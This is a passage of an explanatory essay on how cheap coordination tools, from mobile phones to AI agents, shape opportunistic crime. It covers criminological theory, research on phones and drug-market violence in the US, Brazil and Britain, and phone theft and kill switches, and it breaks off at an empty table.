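# Cheap coordination tools, opportunistic crime and what AI agents add

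## Why some crimes need little planning, and what cheap communication changes

Opportunistic crimes are everyday crimes such as snatching a bag from the back of a chair, stealing a parcel from a doorstep, or sending the same scam text to every number on a list. They rely on opportunistic targeting, which means choosing victims because they are easy to reach and poorly protected, not because of who they are. The offender still has to find a victim and know what to do, and often has to bring in a helper or a buyer. Coordination tools, such as phones, messaging apps and social media, have reduced this work by making it easier to find, reach or organise people. The newest of these tools is the AI agent, a language model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps.

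One hypothesis is that cheap coordination tools have shifted crime toward easy targets and less skilled offenders, and that AI agents will push it further the same way. This could be wrong for several reasons. Phones help witnesses reach the police as well as helping dealers reach buyers. Easy access to information about people might help offenders pick victims for their wealth, which is roughly the opposite of opportunistic targeting. The tools might also have only moved around crimes that would have happened anyway. Telling these possibilities apart takes a little theory, most of which criminologists developed before smartphones.

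### Opportunity as a cause of crime

In 1979 Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published the routine activity approach, which holds that a predatory crime happens when a motivated offender and a suitable target meet in the absence of a capable guardian. A guardian is any person or device whose presence discourages or interrupts a crime. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a paper for the British Home Office, Felson and Clarke (1998) stress that the guardian is seldom a police officer and is usually someone like a neighbour or a doorman, who prevents crime simply by being there. Because Cohen and Felson took the offender as given, their approach shows how crime can rise with no change in anyone's criminal inclinations, provided that targets multiply or guardians go elsewhere. Felson and Clarke explain the burglary wave of the 1960s and 1970s this way. More women took full-time jobs, so more homes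 stood empty by day, and the goods inside got lighter. They report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television set on sale. Two series that both trend over the same years will often correlate, so this is weak evidence by itself, but the mechanism is plausible.

The rational choice perspective, which Ronald Clarke and Derek Cornish developed in the 1980s, explains the same event from the offender's side. Offenders weigh what they stand to gain against the effort and the risk, if only for a moment and on poor information. In an example from Felson's chapter in *The Reasoning Criminal*, a 1986 collection, a parent leaves a window open while fetching the children from school, which gives a passer-by a choice he did not have ten minutes earlier. Felson and Clarke note that offenders attend far more to the chance that someone will stop them on the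 spot than to eventual punishment. What offenders weigh also differs from crime to crime. In *Understanding Crime Displacement*, Cornish and Clarke (1987) used the term "choice-structuring properties" for the features that distinguish crimes in an offender's eyes, such as the reward, the risk, the expertise required and the need for accomplices. A joyrider, for example, wants acceleration, while someone who strips cars for parts may prefer an older model.

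Crime scripts describe the steps of a crime in order. Cornish (1994), in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, borrowed the idea from cognitive science, where the standard example is a restaurant visit: enter, wait for a table, order, eat, pay, leave. People who know the script follow it without thinking about it. Cornish divided a subway mugging into similar steps: preparation, entry to the station, waiting for the right conditions, the robbery, its aftermath and the exit. Police and security designers care about scripts because a failure at any step can end the crime.

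Cornish also distinguishes opportunism from impulsivity, which observers confuse. A burglar may notice a weak back door on Monday and return on Thursday, and a mugger who seems to act on a whim may be following a routine he has practised many times. So a crime that needs little planning usually still has a procedure. Either the offender has rehearsed it until it takes no thought, or the setting supplies most of it, with the target in plain view and the method obvious. Beginners have had little rehearsal and, in Cornish's account, lack well-developed scripts, so they do best in settings that supply most of the procedure.

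A crime's skill floor is the least ability a person needs to carry it out with a fair chance of success. Felson and Clarke retell a case from the London Underground that shows how much this matters. Ticket machines accepted fake 50p coins that any schoolboy could make from household materials. After engineers modified the machines, fake £1 coins began to appear, and officials thought the problem had simply moved. But only people with metalworking skill and equipment could make the £1 fakes, which turned up at different stations. With this higher skill floor, the £1 fakes never reached 3,500 a month, while the 50p fakes had peaked at close to 95,000.

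### Four tasks, and which tools make them cheaper

Cornish's scenes can be grouped into four tasks that a tool might change: finding a target, learning a method, recruiting and coordinating people, and cashing out, which means turning the proceeds into something the offender can use. Stealing a chocolate bar involves almost none of this. The target is on the shelf, everyone knows the method, and the thief needs no accomplice and can eat the chocolate as it is. Cornish divides professional car theft, by contrast, into theft, concealment, disguise, marketing and disposal. Four of those five stages come after the car is taken, so a tool that only located desirable cars would not help with most of the work.

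An ordinary phone mainly makes coordination easier. Felson and Clarke say a public phone helps make a street corner attractive to drug dealers, because buyers and sellers can use it to reach each other, and they list removing such phones as one remedy. A phone also helps offenders find targets for fraud and threats by letting them call strangers at a distance, though the caller learns little about whoever picks up.

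Apps make several steps of a crime easier. Social media show people's possessions and movements, which makes targets easier to find, and a short video can teach a method to viewers who would never have met anyone able to show them. Messaging apps let an organiser recruit strangers. Marketplace and payment apps help offenders turn stolen goods into money, at least when ordinary buyers want the goods.

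An AI agent saves labour. A person with an app still has to search, read and write. An agent can in principle search through and compare many possible targets, explain a step that a beginner has got wrong, and correspond with several helpers at once. It seems to help least with cashing out. It can list goods for sale or draft instructions, but stolen property still needs a buyer, and stolen money still needs an account that somebody is willing to put at risk. These are possible uses of the tools, and it is an empirical question how much offenders use them and whether that changes who suffers.

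Cashing out deserves more attention than it usually gets, because difficulty there can hold back the whole crime. American police forces used to open shopfronts that posed as buyers of stolen goods, then arrest the people who came to sell. Felson and Clarke describe a study of one such operation, aimed at car thieves, in which researchers mapped thefts around the shop. At the least, the operation drew car theft toward its own neighbourhood. Felson and Clarke are more interested in the possibility that it also caused additional thefts, which may have happened because a ready buyer made cashing out easier.

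### When a crime pays

Economists, beginning with Gary Becker in the 1960s, treat offending as a comparison of expected gains and costs. *Enduring Individual Differences and Rational Choice Theories of Crime* sets this tradition beside the criminologists' work on how offenders select targets, and one line of algebra is enough to join them. A crime pays when

pV > s + c + qF

where p is the chance of success and V is the value of the take. On the cost side, s is the search cost (the time, money and risk an offender spends to find one suitable target), c is the cost of carrying out the crime, q is the chance of being caught and F is the cost of the punishment.

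Suppose an offender has an even chance of taking £200, so p = 0.5 and the expected take is £100. Finding a victim costs £80 in time and trouble, the act itself costs £10, and the expected punishment, qF, is £20. The total cost is £110, so the offender expects to lose £10. If a coordination tool cuts the search cost to £5, the total falls to £35 and the offender expects to gain £65. But if the tool also leaves records, or if victims and bystanders carry it too, the expected punishment might rise to £90. The total cost would then be £105, and the offender would expect to lose £5.

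These numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence about actual crime, but they illustrate when an offender's decision would change. With the original punishment, the crime was worthwhile only if search cost less than £70, so a tool that cut the cost from £80 to £75 would have made no difference to this offender. Once search costs £5, the expected punishment has to exceed £85 to deter him. Whether a tool encourages crime therefore depends on how much it changes both the cost of search and the expected punishment. Tools usually change both, so knowing that search got cheaper isn't enough to predict the result.

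Skill affects p, the offender's success rate. With search at £5 and the original punishment, the offender needs p to be above 17.5 percent to cover costs of £35. A beginner who succeeds one time in ten expects to take £20 and loses money on average. If a tool doubles that success rate to one in five, the expected take rises to £40 and the crime is worth trying, even though search still costs £5. Tools can therefore increase crime by lowering the skill it requires, an effect that a study of search costs alone would miss.

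Cheap search can make offenders either less selective or more so. When search cost £80, only a victim worth more than £220 repaid the effort. At £5, anyone worth more than £70 does, which brings many modest victims into range, as the hypothesis predicts. But an offender can also afford to look longer for a better victim. Suppose he looks over ten people at £5 each and finds one who would yield £400. The expected take is £200, the costs are £50 for looking plus the usual £30, and the profit is £120. Robbing the first acceptable person would have made £65. At the old price, the same ten looks would have cost £800, far more than the expected take. Looking further is worthwhile as long as the expected improvement from one more look exceeds its price, so offenders become more selective as the price falls.

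Which effect wins depends partly on how much victims differ. If they are all much alike, there is nothing to gain from sifting. It also depends on what the offender sifts for. Someone who examines a hundred houses to find the one with no lock is still engaged in opportunistic targeting, only more thoroughly, since the reason for the choice is still poor protection. Someone who examines a hundred people to find the richest has moved away from it. This is Cornish's point about impulsivity again: evidence that offenders search with care does not settle which kind of targeting they practise. (Fraud has its own version of the problem, because there the expensive part often begins only after a victim replies.)

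The inequality is crude in other ways. Offenders act on the risks they perceive, which may be badly wrong. If they barely think about distant punishment, as Felson and Clarke say, F matters less than the inequality implies. V can also include rewards other than money. A teenager who steals a car to drive it or to impress friends gets something that isn't reflected in the car's resale price.

### Natural experiments and displacement

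To learn whether an opportunity causes crime, researchers would ideally create it in some places, withhold it in others and compare the amount of crime. Felson and Clarke observe that doing this with burglary would be unethical, so the true experiments in this field deal with small temptations. For example, people who find a stamped letter in the street are less likely to post it if it contains money. For serious crime, researchers mostly rely on natural experiments, in which an outside event, such as a new law or a change in a product, alters conditions for only some people or places, or on a known date. Researchers then compare the results much as if they had arranged the change themselves.

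Motorcycle helmets gave criminologists one of their favourites. In 1980 Germany introduced on-the-spot fines for riding without a helmet. The purpose was road safety, but a thief who took a motorcycle on the spur of the moment was now conspicuous unless he happened to have a helmet with him. Felson and Clarke give the national totals:

| Year | Motorcycles stolen | Cars stolen | Bicycles stolen |
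|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 153,153 | 64,131 | 358,865 |
| 1983 | 118,550 | 82,211 | 415,398 |
| 1986 | 54,208 | 70,245 | 301,890 |

Motorcycle theft fell by nearly two thirds, which suggests that many of the thefts had been unplanned. Some of the crime may instead have been displaced, meaning that it moved to another place, time, target or method when one opportunity was closed. (Felson and Clarke add movement to another kind of crime.) By 1986 the increase in car theft amounted to about 6 percent of the fall in motorcycle theft, and bicycle theft was below its starting level, which supports the view that most of the thefts simply stopped. The evidence for this was weaker in 1983, when motorcycle thefts were down by about 34,600 and car thefts were up by about 18,100. A critic could have argued then that half of the missing thefts had moved to cars. The later figures make that argument hard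 to sustain, but the difference between the two years shows that conclusions about displacement can depend heavily on when the measurement ends.

Coverage matters as much as timing. Clarke (2012), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief. Really? And So What?*, recalls an early comparison of steering-column locks in England and Germany. England required the locks only on new cars, and thieves turned to older ones, which were an easy substitute. Germany required them on every car, and car theft dropped at once and stayed down.

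Displacement does happen, but reviews of the evidence suggest that it is usually partial. Felson and Clarke cite a Dutch review of 55 studies, of which 22 found no displacement and the other 33 found less crime displaced than prevented. A 2009 review by Guerette and Bowers covered 102 studies, and by Clarke's account 68 of them showed no displacement. In 39, crime also fell outside the area or targets that the prevention measure covered, apparently because offenders overestimated its reach. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits. But evaluators find displacement only where they look for it. If a thief switched from stealing motorcycles to cheque fraud, the fraud would not appear in any table of stolen vehicles. As more crime moves online, there are more places where evaluators could miss displacement.

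The effects of coordination tools are hard to test for two further reasons. First, a helmet law takes effect on a known date in a known place, but mobile phones spread nearly everywhere within a few years, alongside many other changes, so a clean comparison group is hard to find. Second, most of the evidence above comes from closing opportunities, whereas the hypothesis is about opening them. Felson and Clarke consider it undeniable that if removing an opportunity reduces crime, providing one must increase it. That seems a little hasty, because the helmet figures show that existing thieves gave up when stealing became more trouble, not that honest people would start if it became easier. Felson and Clarke do think this happens, citing a shop with careless security, which draws in more shoplifters and makes each of them more efficient. Clarke goes further and holds that a proliferation of easy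 opportunities can draw in people with no prior disposition to crime, though he concedes that the evidence for such claims needs strengthening.

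## Mobile phones and street drug dealing

The United States had about five million mobile phone subscribers in 1990 and 100 million in 2000. Over the same ten years, the annual number of homicides fell by more than a third. In *It's the Phone, Stupid*, Edlund and Machado (2019) argue that the spread of phones caused part of this fall by leaving drug gangs with less to fight over. Phones spread too fast for an ideal natural experiment, but some counties got better service sooner than others, and Edlund and Machado use that variation in their analysis.

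### Why a street corner was worth fighting over

Before mobile phones, American drug users could buy from strangers at open street markets. Buyer and seller had to find each other by sight, so they needed a place that was open to the public but that police and disapproving neighbours rarely watched, such as a neglected block, an underpass or the common areas of a housing project. Each city had a limited number of these places. Holding one as turf was valuable because a gang could spot rival sellers, chase them off and charge more than it could have in open competition.

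Gangs couldn't go to court to protect their turf, so they defended it with violence. Edlund and Machado quote research on New York's crack trade in the late 1980s, when crew leaders hired "protectors" with a reputation for being unpredictable, and teenagers learned that acting crazy and showing a gun could get them work. In their account, drug dealing turns lethal when it is illegal, profitable and dependent on territory, and nobody is sure who would win a fight. The uncertainty matters because a secure monopolist has no rival to fight and a market open to anyone offers no privileged position to win, so they expect the most violence between those extremes.

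Phones let buyers and sellers arrange to meet anywhere. In the first version of the paper, Edlund and Machado add that a phone lets the seller handle payment and delivery separately, or choose a place where a robbery is less likely. Sellers who no longer needed a gang's corner could sell without its permission. More people could sell, which should have lowered prices and profits and made joining a gang less appealing. In Pocket's *The collapsing crime rates of the 90s*, Edlund says that people still sell and take drugs but that the connection with violence has changed.

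Several trends fit this explanation. In 2015 dollars, the price of a gram of heroin fell from about $300 in 1990 to about $100 in 2015, with the steepest fall between 1994 and 2001. Victims in a national survey blamed gang members for almost 10 percent of violent crimes in the mid-1990s, and that share had halved by the end of the decade. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, counties had more homicides in the years when they had more overdose deaths. After that, the two were no longer correlated, although overdose deaths kept rising. Any of these trends could have another cause (heroin may have become cheaper because suppliers got better at smuggling it), so the argument depends mainly on the county comparison.

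### The evidence from antennas

Edlund and Machado had no county figures on phone ownership for most of the 1990s, so they used antennas as a stand-in. The Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, keeps a register of antenna structures more than 200 feet tall, with the location and year of construction of each. More structures generally mean better service. Edlund and Machado calculated the number per 1,000 square miles for nearly every county in the contiguous United States and matched it to death certificates from 1970 to 2009, leaving out 1989 because the records were incomplete. This gave them about 120,000 observations, each covering one county in one year. In its basic form, their model is

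H<sub>ct</sub> = βA<sub>ct</sub> + α<sub>c</sub> + α<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>ct</sub>

where H is the number of homicides per 100,000 people in county c and year t, and A is the density of antenna structures. The term α<sub>c</sub> absorbs whatever stays constant about a county, α<sub>t</sub> absorbs whatever affected the whole country in a given year, and ε is what remains unexplained. The number of interest is β, the change in the homicide rate that goes with one more structure per 1,000 square miles. Without the county term the relationship is positive, presumably because cities have both more antennas and more killings. It turns negative once Edlund and Machado compare each county with itself over time.

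Interpreting β as the effect of phones requires assuming that the timing of construction within a county was unrelated to other causes of homicide. Edlund and Machado consider this reasonable for the 1990s, when new technology and regulation drove the expansion. Digital networks, which carried far more calls, arrived in 1991, and Congress opened more of the radio spectrum in 1993. Phones also became affordable for ordinary buyers and sellers. One handset cost about $4,000 in 1983, but by 1994 competing models cost around $600. That same year, prepaid service removed the need for a contract or identification.

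Edlund and Machado estimated β separately for each decade. The 95 percent intervals below follow from the standard errors they report.

| Decade | State of phone service | Estimate of β | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Towers but no service | −0.020 | −0.24 to 0.20 |
| 1980s | Expensive, few users | −0.139 | −0.31 to 0.04 |
| 1990s | Rapid spread to the mass market | −0.151 | −0.27 to −0.03 |
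| 2000s | Basic service near saturation | −0.001 | −0.04 to 0.03 |

Only the interval for the 1990s excludes zero, as they predicted. The other decades help their case less than they suggest. They treat the 1970s as a placebo test, since towers that carried no calls should have had no effect on drug dealing. But the interval for that decade is wide enough to include the 1990s estimate, so the test can't rule out a similar relationship in a decade without phones. The estimate for the 1980s is nearly as large as the one for the 1990s, at a time when few street dealers or their customers could have afforded a mobile phone. (Pagers were common among dealers by then, but Edlund and Machado think they mostly changed how dealers dealt with suppliers.)

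The pattern across places and victims is more convincing. In data pooled over the four decades, the relationship is clear in urban counties, strongest in the central counties of metropolitan areas, and statistically insignificant in rural counties, which had few street markets to begin with. In the 1990s, it is consistently negative for Black and Hispanic men aged 15 to 39, the group with the highest gang membership. For white men, it is close to zero and statistically significant only among those aged 15 to 19.

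The reports that police forces voluntarily file with the FBI add the circumstances of each killing and the victim's relationship to the killer, but they cover only about half of the urban homicides of the 1990s. The next table converts the coefficients for those counties into the percentage fall associated with ten more antenna structures per 1,000 square miles, roughly the increase in urban counties over the decade.

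| Kind of killing | Estimated fall | Significant at the 5 percent level |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs or gangs | 27% | Yes |
| Robbery and other theft | 26% | Yes |
| Arguments | 16% | Yes |
| Other known circumstances | 3% | No |
| By strangers | 15% | Yes |
| By friends and acquaintances | 10% | No |
| Of wives | 1% | No |
| Of girlfriends | 8% | Yes |

The result for killings of wives is a fairly precise null, with an interval that excludes a fall of more than about 8 percent. These killings also fell in the 1990s, so if antennas had merely gone up wherever life was getting safer, they should have tracked these killings too. The null result also counts against the idea that phones reduced killings mainly by helping people call the police, the deterrent effect that earlier studies of phones and crime had emphasised.

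Killings of girlfriends are harder to explain. Edlund and Machado were surprised to find that killings within the family also declined. They suggest that low-level dealers are typically unmarried men who live with their parents, and that fewer of them kept guns at home once gang work paid less. That's possible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it makes the theory harder to contradict.

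### How many killings phones might have prevented

Edlund and Machado estimate that phones account for 1,900 to 2,900 of the fall in annual homicides between 1990 and 2000. Death certificates record 27,218 homicides in 1990 and 17,321 in 2000, a drop of 9,897. The upper estimate comes from urban counties in the 1990s, where β was −0.154 and antenna density rose by 9.4 structures per 1,000 square miles:

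0.154 × 9.4 ≈ 1.45 fewer homicides per 100,000 people

About 200 million people lived in these counties, so 1.45 per 100,000 comes to 2,900. Edlund and Machado don't show how they reached the lower figure, but they report a smaller coefficient, −0.103, for urban counties over all four decades, and the same calculation then gives about 1,940.

The range of 1,900 to 2,900 therefore seems to reflect a choice between two estimates, without the statistical uncertainty in each. The standard error on the larger coefficient implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 600 to 5,200 fewer killings a year. Even 600 fewer would be a considerable benefit from a technology that nobody introduced to reduce crime, but it would be only 6 percent of the decline, compared with 29 percent for 2,900.

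### Objections and checks

The crack epidemic also receded in the 1990s, and police forces changed their methods. Researchers have credited imprisonment, the removal of lead from the environment and the legalisation of abortion a generation earlier with reducing crime too. Edlund and Machado's best answer is to compare counties within the same metropolitan area in the same year, which rules out a regional boom or a change that affected the whole metropolitan area equally. The coefficient barely changes with this comparison. It shrinks to −0.121 when they also allow for anything that affected a whole state in a given year, and to −0.146 when they add a measure of earlier access to abortion. Rising employment might have reduced crime by itself, but they found no sign that antennas went up where employment was rising.

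These checks do less to rule out causes specific to city centres. Central counties had both the largest increase in antenna density and the largest fall in homicide, so better policing downtown, or the end of a crack trade concentrated there, could produce much the same pattern. When Edlund and Machado look only at central counties and give each metropolitan area its own trend, the coefficient shrinks from −0.200 to −0.067, and the share of those counties' decline that phones would explain drops from about 26 percent to about 9 percent. They reply that most metropolitan areas have only one central county, so a separate trend will absorb some of the real effect. That's fair, but it also means the data can't easily separate phones from anything else that was improving steadily in the same places.

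Antennas are also an imperfect measure, because some carry television, radio or emergency communications and the register doesn't record which. Edlund and Machado argue that these uses were mature by 1973, so most antennas built later served mobile communication. Any that improved police radio would still be a problem, since better police radio could reduce crime directly.

The Washington Times (2019) reported that the paper had stirred debate among criminologists and had not been peer reviewed. It was still a working paper when Edlund and Machado revised it that October, and their estimate remains one team's analysis of an indirect measure. They don't claim that phones explain most of what happened. Baltimore's homicide rate in 2017 was 16 times New York's, and they note that phone ownership can hardly account for the difference. The evidence makes it likely that phones reduced drug-related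 killing in American cities, but the size of the reduction is much less certain.

### Prison phones in Brazil

The American argument depends on phones making it harder for any one group to control the market, but in Brazil phones may have reduced killing by helping one gang take control. According to Edlund and Machado's summary of a 2018 paper, the economists Jefferson Bertolai and Luiz Scorzafave argue that inmates used mobile phones to coordinate attacks on rival gang members inside prison, until one gang dominated the prison system. That gave the gang power over dealers outside, because a dealer who was arrested would probably end up in a prison it controlled.

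The published version, *Property rights’ emergence in illicit drug markets* (Bertolai and Scorzafave, 2021), models what happens once a gang has reached that position. When prison gangs compete, dealers outside can gain customers and territory by force, so some violence persists. A dominant gang prefers an agreement that divides the market and can enforce one, so the market becomes peaceful. Bertolai and Scorzafave explore this prediction with Brazilian data. Their leading case is the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC), a gang that inmates founded in a São Paulo prison in 1993.

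Biderman, De Mello and colleagues (2018), in *Pax Monopolista and Crime*, tested the idea in the city of São Paulo by examining what happened to crime when the PCC entered a favela. They associate the PCC's presence with 11 percent less violent crime and no change in property crime. This fits a gang that stops its dealers from fighting but has little interest in stopping theft. Researchers still disagree about how much of São Paulo's wider fall in homicide the PCC explains. The favela comparison also measures the effect of the gang's control, not of the phones that may have helped establish it.

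Phones were still probably important to that control. InSight Crime, which investigates organised crime in Latin America, attributes much of the PCC's success to its ability to communicate between prisons and with the outside. The peace also depended on the gang's willingness to keep it. In May 2006 the PCC used smuggled phones to coordinate a revolt across 84 prison units and more than 300 attacks outside them, in which 52 police and prison officers died.

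### County lines in Britain

British gangs have used phones to expand into new places. In county lines dealing, a city gang sells drugs, mainly crack cocaine and heroin, in smaller towns through a dedicated phone number. The Home Office's *Evaluation of the County Lines Programme (updated) (January 2020 to January 2025)* (2025) describes how these gangs use children and vulnerable adults to move and store the drugs and money, often under threat of violence. The number is valuable to the gang because customers can keep calling it after police arrest the courier who used to meet them.

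Whoever controls the line can stay in the city while someone else carries the drugs. Boys aged 15 to 17 are most at risk of becoming that someone, according to police findings in Drink and Drugs News' *Save the children*. Gangs typically win them over with money and gifts, then hold them through threats or debt bondage, which means forcing them to work off a debt. Some boys described being trafficked to houses across the country and going without food or heat. (Organisers who recruit minors online to carry out violence pass on the risk in a similar way.)

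Police counted more than 6,500 county lines in England, Scotland and Wales in the year to March 2025, according to Police Professional's *County Lines threat remains ‘significant’ and continues to evolve, report finds*. Enforcement has increased a great deal. The Home Office's *County Lines Programme overview* (2025) reports 3,042 line closures and 8,226 arrests under its programme between July 2024 and September 2025. In the same period, police referred 4,323 people to safeguarding services and prosecutors charged 1,614 line holders, the people who run the lines. Newer Home Office figures, in Black Country Radio's *Knife murders in UK drop by a quarter*, show 2,833 closures and 7,381 arrests in 2025 to 2026, which the Home Office called the programme's best year on record.

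Yet according to the National Crime Agency's *Harm to individuals* (2026), the number of lines was probably about the same in 2025 as in 2024. If so, either gangs were replacing lines nearly as fast as police closed them, or police were finding lines they had previously missed. Replacement would not be surprising, since a new phone number costs almost nothing, though a gang that has lost its customer list presumably needs longer to rebuild it.

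The business has also become more local. *County Lines changing to a more localised business model, report shows* (Jacques, 2024) reports that the number of lines crossing a police force boundary fell by 12.2 percent in the year to March 2024, while the number staying within one force's area rose by 232 percent. Police recorded fewer children in any role that year, but it is hard to know whether gangs were using fewer of them, because police practice is changing too. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *Annual County lines report* for the following year interprets a fall in the number of children charged as a shift toward treating them as victims. The National Crime Agency also reports a significant rise in lines that operate through social media, so counts based on phone numbers may become a less reliable measure of the trade.

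Phone-based dealing is still violent. The Home Office evaluation compared four city forces that received programme money with forces elsewhere in England and Wales that its analysts believed the programme had not affected. It estimates that the programme reduced hospital admissions for stabbings in the four city areas by 25 percent, or about 672 a year. This estimate is somewhat uncertain because only four forces received the money, and for three of them the "after" period begins in April 2020, just after the start of the first national lockdown, which may have changed life in large cities more than elsewhere. Police-recorded violence rose by about 20 percent in the same areas relative to the comparison forces, which the evaluation attributes partly to better recording and more intensive policing.

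Even taken at face value, the Home Office finding doesn't contradict Edlund and Machado. They compare drug markets before and after phones became common, whereas the Home Office compares phone-based dealing under heavier and lighter enforcement. Dealing by phone could be less violent than dealing on a corner and still put many people in hospital. The fall in stabbings also doesn't show that the phone lines caused violence. Three quarters of the people charged under the programme had a history of violence or weapons offences, and arresting them could have reduced stabbings by itself.

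Territory still matters in Britain as well. *Criminal Property Rights Suppress Violence in Urban Drug Markets* (Campana, Giovannetti and colleagues, 2025) studied Merseyside, one of the main areas from which county lines gangs operate. It found that violence involving organised groups was concentrated in the areas with the most revenue, while the groups mainly controlled areas with middling or low revenue. This resembles Edlund and Machado's condition that a fight needs both a prize and some doubt about who will win it. It also suggests that widespread phone ownership has not made all places equally good for selling drugs.

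### What happened to the risk

Mobile phones weakened drug organisations whose power came from controlling where people could buy, but helped those that had other ways to control dealers or couriers. In American cities, places to meet customers had been scarce, and phones made them much less valuable. In Brazil, a dominant gang could still punish anyone who went to prison, and phones extended its reach. In Britain, a gang could build a customer base around a single phone number and staff it with people it could replace.

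Only part of this evidence fits the hypothesis that coordination tools shift crime toward easy targets and less skilled offenders. If Edlund and Machado are right, phones made it easier for small sellers to enter the American market without a gang, which is a shift toward people with fewer criminal resources. But drug buyers want sellers to find them, so easier search in this market doesn't make selecting victims more efficient. County lines gangs come closer to opportunistic targeting when they recruit, because they look for children who are easy to reach and have few adults protecting them. After recruitment, the gangs' work takes planning and sustained control. The courier carries the drugs, meets the customers and risks robbery and arrest, while the person who holds the phone can be in another city.

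## Phones, a delivery app and street theft

Unlike a drug deal, a street theft has an unwilling victim, usually a stranger who happened to be nearby and looked easy to rob, so it is a nearly pure case of opportunistic targeting. A victim or bystander with a phone can call the police at once, so in the inequality pV > s + c + qF, phones should raise q, the offender's chance of getting caught. But the phone itself is worth stealing, which raises V, the value of the take. Apps can also give would-be offenders a better option than theft. In the Brazilian state of São Paulo, theft fell after a food delivery platform arrived and began paying young men for legal work.

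### Phones as guardians

American crime rates fell by about a third between 1991 and 2001. *Mobile Phones and Crime Deterrence* (Klick, MacDonald and Stratmann, 2012) suggests that mobile phones contributed, especially to the fall in rape and assault, because attacking a stranger is riskier when anyone nearby can call for help. MacDonald explained in WHYY's *Do cell phones explain 1990s drop in crime?* that people no longer had to find a payphone first. He and his co-authors compared American states from 1999 to 2007 and found that violent crime fell further where phone subscriptions grew faster. They call the association strong but say their data don't support any causal claim, and MacDonald describes phones as only a contributing factor.

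Their caution is warranted, because states where subscriptions grew quickly may have differed in other ways, such as rising incomes. The data also begin in 1999, after most of the decline they want to explain. Their theory concerns attacks by strangers, but victims of rape and assault often know the attacker, so robbery would have been a more natural crime to test.

The criminologists Orrick and Piquero tried to replicate and extend this work and found nearly the reverse. In national figures from 1984 to 2009, after they controlled for other explanations of the crime decline, growth in phone ownership was associated with lower property crime but had very little relationship with violent crime.

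The studies' designs are more likely to explain their disagreement than the way the FBI groups offences. Aggravated assault makes up more than half of the FBI's violent crime index, so a large fall in assault should have shown up there. A comparison of states can control for whatever affected the whole country in a given year, but it can mistake some other difference between states for an effect of phones. A national series has no comparison group, and 26 years of annual data is little for separating the effect of phones from those of imprisonment, policing and the economy. The two studies also overlap for only nine years. Neither design can distinguish the effect of bystanders' calls from the decline of drug turf that Edlund and Machado describe, since both would reduce violence as phones spread.

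Phones make crimes easier to report as well as easier to prevent, so police figures can rise while actual crime falls. This would hide part of any deterrent effect, perhaps more for street fights, which bystanders can now report, than for burglaries, which insured victims had to report anyway. That could be one reason Orrick and Piquero found so little effect on violent crime.

Mobile network outages offer a cleaner test because they remove service from one area for a short time, usually for reasons unrelated to local crime, so researchers can compare crime with and without working phones. Felka, Hinz and Mihale-Wilson (2020), in *Mobile Phones and Crime*, used outages in San Francisco between March 2017 and March 2018 as a natural experiment, and they describe the network's effect as protective. *Mobile ICT Outages and Public Safety* (2026) makes a similar comparison and finds that outages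 increase property crime more in disadvantaged areas than in wealthy ones. Poorer areas may have fewer other guardians, such as doormen and monitored alarms.

Outages disable offenders' phones too, so these studies measure the net effect of phones on both sides. Outages also make crimes harder to report, so an increase in recorded crime is, if anything, an underestimate. But an outage that came with a power cut would darken streets and disable alarms as well. And we can't infer from a short failure in a city that depends on phones how much safer phones made the cities of the 1990s, where people had payphones and different habits. The outage studies are still the best evidence here that phones raise q. Phones probably also lower p, the offender's chance of success, because a quick call can interrupt a theft.

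### Phones as loot

By 1995, thieves were taking about 16,000 phones a month in the United Kingdom, according to Shaw in The Spectator. Farrell (2015), in *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, notes that phone theft then rose for two decades while many other crimes declined. He attributes the increase to a growing supply of suitable targets. In mid-2013 a top-of-the-range iPhone cost more than $1,500 at one North American retailer, and owners routinely took theirs out in the street. An experienced police officer who spoke to Farrell guessed that stealing two phones a day was easier and more profitable than dealing drugs.

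Thieves also preferred some phone models to others. In *Stop Thief! How data can help prevent mobile phone theft*, Ruda, Bradon and Halpern (2014) analysed more than 100,000 phone thefts in London between August 2012 and January 2014. To find out which models thieves wanted, they needed to know how common each model was, but only the phone companies had that information. They estimated it roughly from thefts in which the thief couldn't have known what phone he was getting, such as the theft of a handbag with a phone inside. They then took the thefts where the thief probably saw the phone first, and divided each model's share of those thefts by its share of the first group. iPhones were among the models most at risk. A thief who prefers iPhones is choosing for value as well as ease, but he needs only a glance to choose, and the choice has little to do with who the owner is.

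If thieves take phones for their value, one remedy is to make stolen phones worthless. Every handset has a serial number, and since 1996 networks have been able to share a list of stolen handsets and block them. Farrell explains why this blacklisting worked less well than hoped. By 2012 only eight countries had connected all their networks to the shared list, so exporters could sell stolen phones elsewhere. Criminals also learned to change the serial numbers, and a study Farrell cites estimated that 5 to 8 percent of phones in use in Britain had altered ones.

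A kill switch goes further by letting the owner disable the phone remotely. Apple introduced its version, Activation Lock, in its iOS 7 update in September 2013. Ruda and colleagues report that over the next 100 days, thefts of Apple phones in London fell from roughly double those of Samsung phones to around one and a half times as many. A reader who checked their chart objected that Apple thefts had fallen from about 155 a day to 120 while Samsung thefts stayed between 40 and 50, so the ratio went from nearly four to nearly three. By either account, Apple thefts fell by about a quarter relative to Samsung thefts.

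American figures showed the same trend. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reports that after Apple introduced Activation Lock, robberies of its products fell by 19 percent in New York and 38 percent in San Francisco. Thefts of Samsung products increased, and New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, concluded that criminals had switched to phones without the lock. English car thieves had similarly switched to older cars when only new ones had steering locks.

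In San Francisco, robberies and thefts of iPhones fell by 40 percent from 2013 to 2014, while robberies and thefts of all kinds fell by 22 percent, according to CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction*. Relative to that general decline, iPhone thefts fell by about 23 percent and smartphone thefts as a whole by only about 6 percent. These figures somewhat understate the effect, because the general total includes stolen phones. The kill switch seems to have done much more for iPhone owners than for smartphone owners as a whole.

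CIO also reports that smartphone thefts from people in London fell by 40 percent in a year. It is hard to find a lasting improvement of that size in later figures. Shaw reports that the Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, received 91,000 reports of stolen phones in 2022, and that the number had hardly changed in ten years. A narrower count, which covers only phones taken from the person or by robbery, appears in The Independent's *Stop releasing phone thieves who reoffend, Met police chief urges courts*:

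| Year | Thefts from the person | Robberies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
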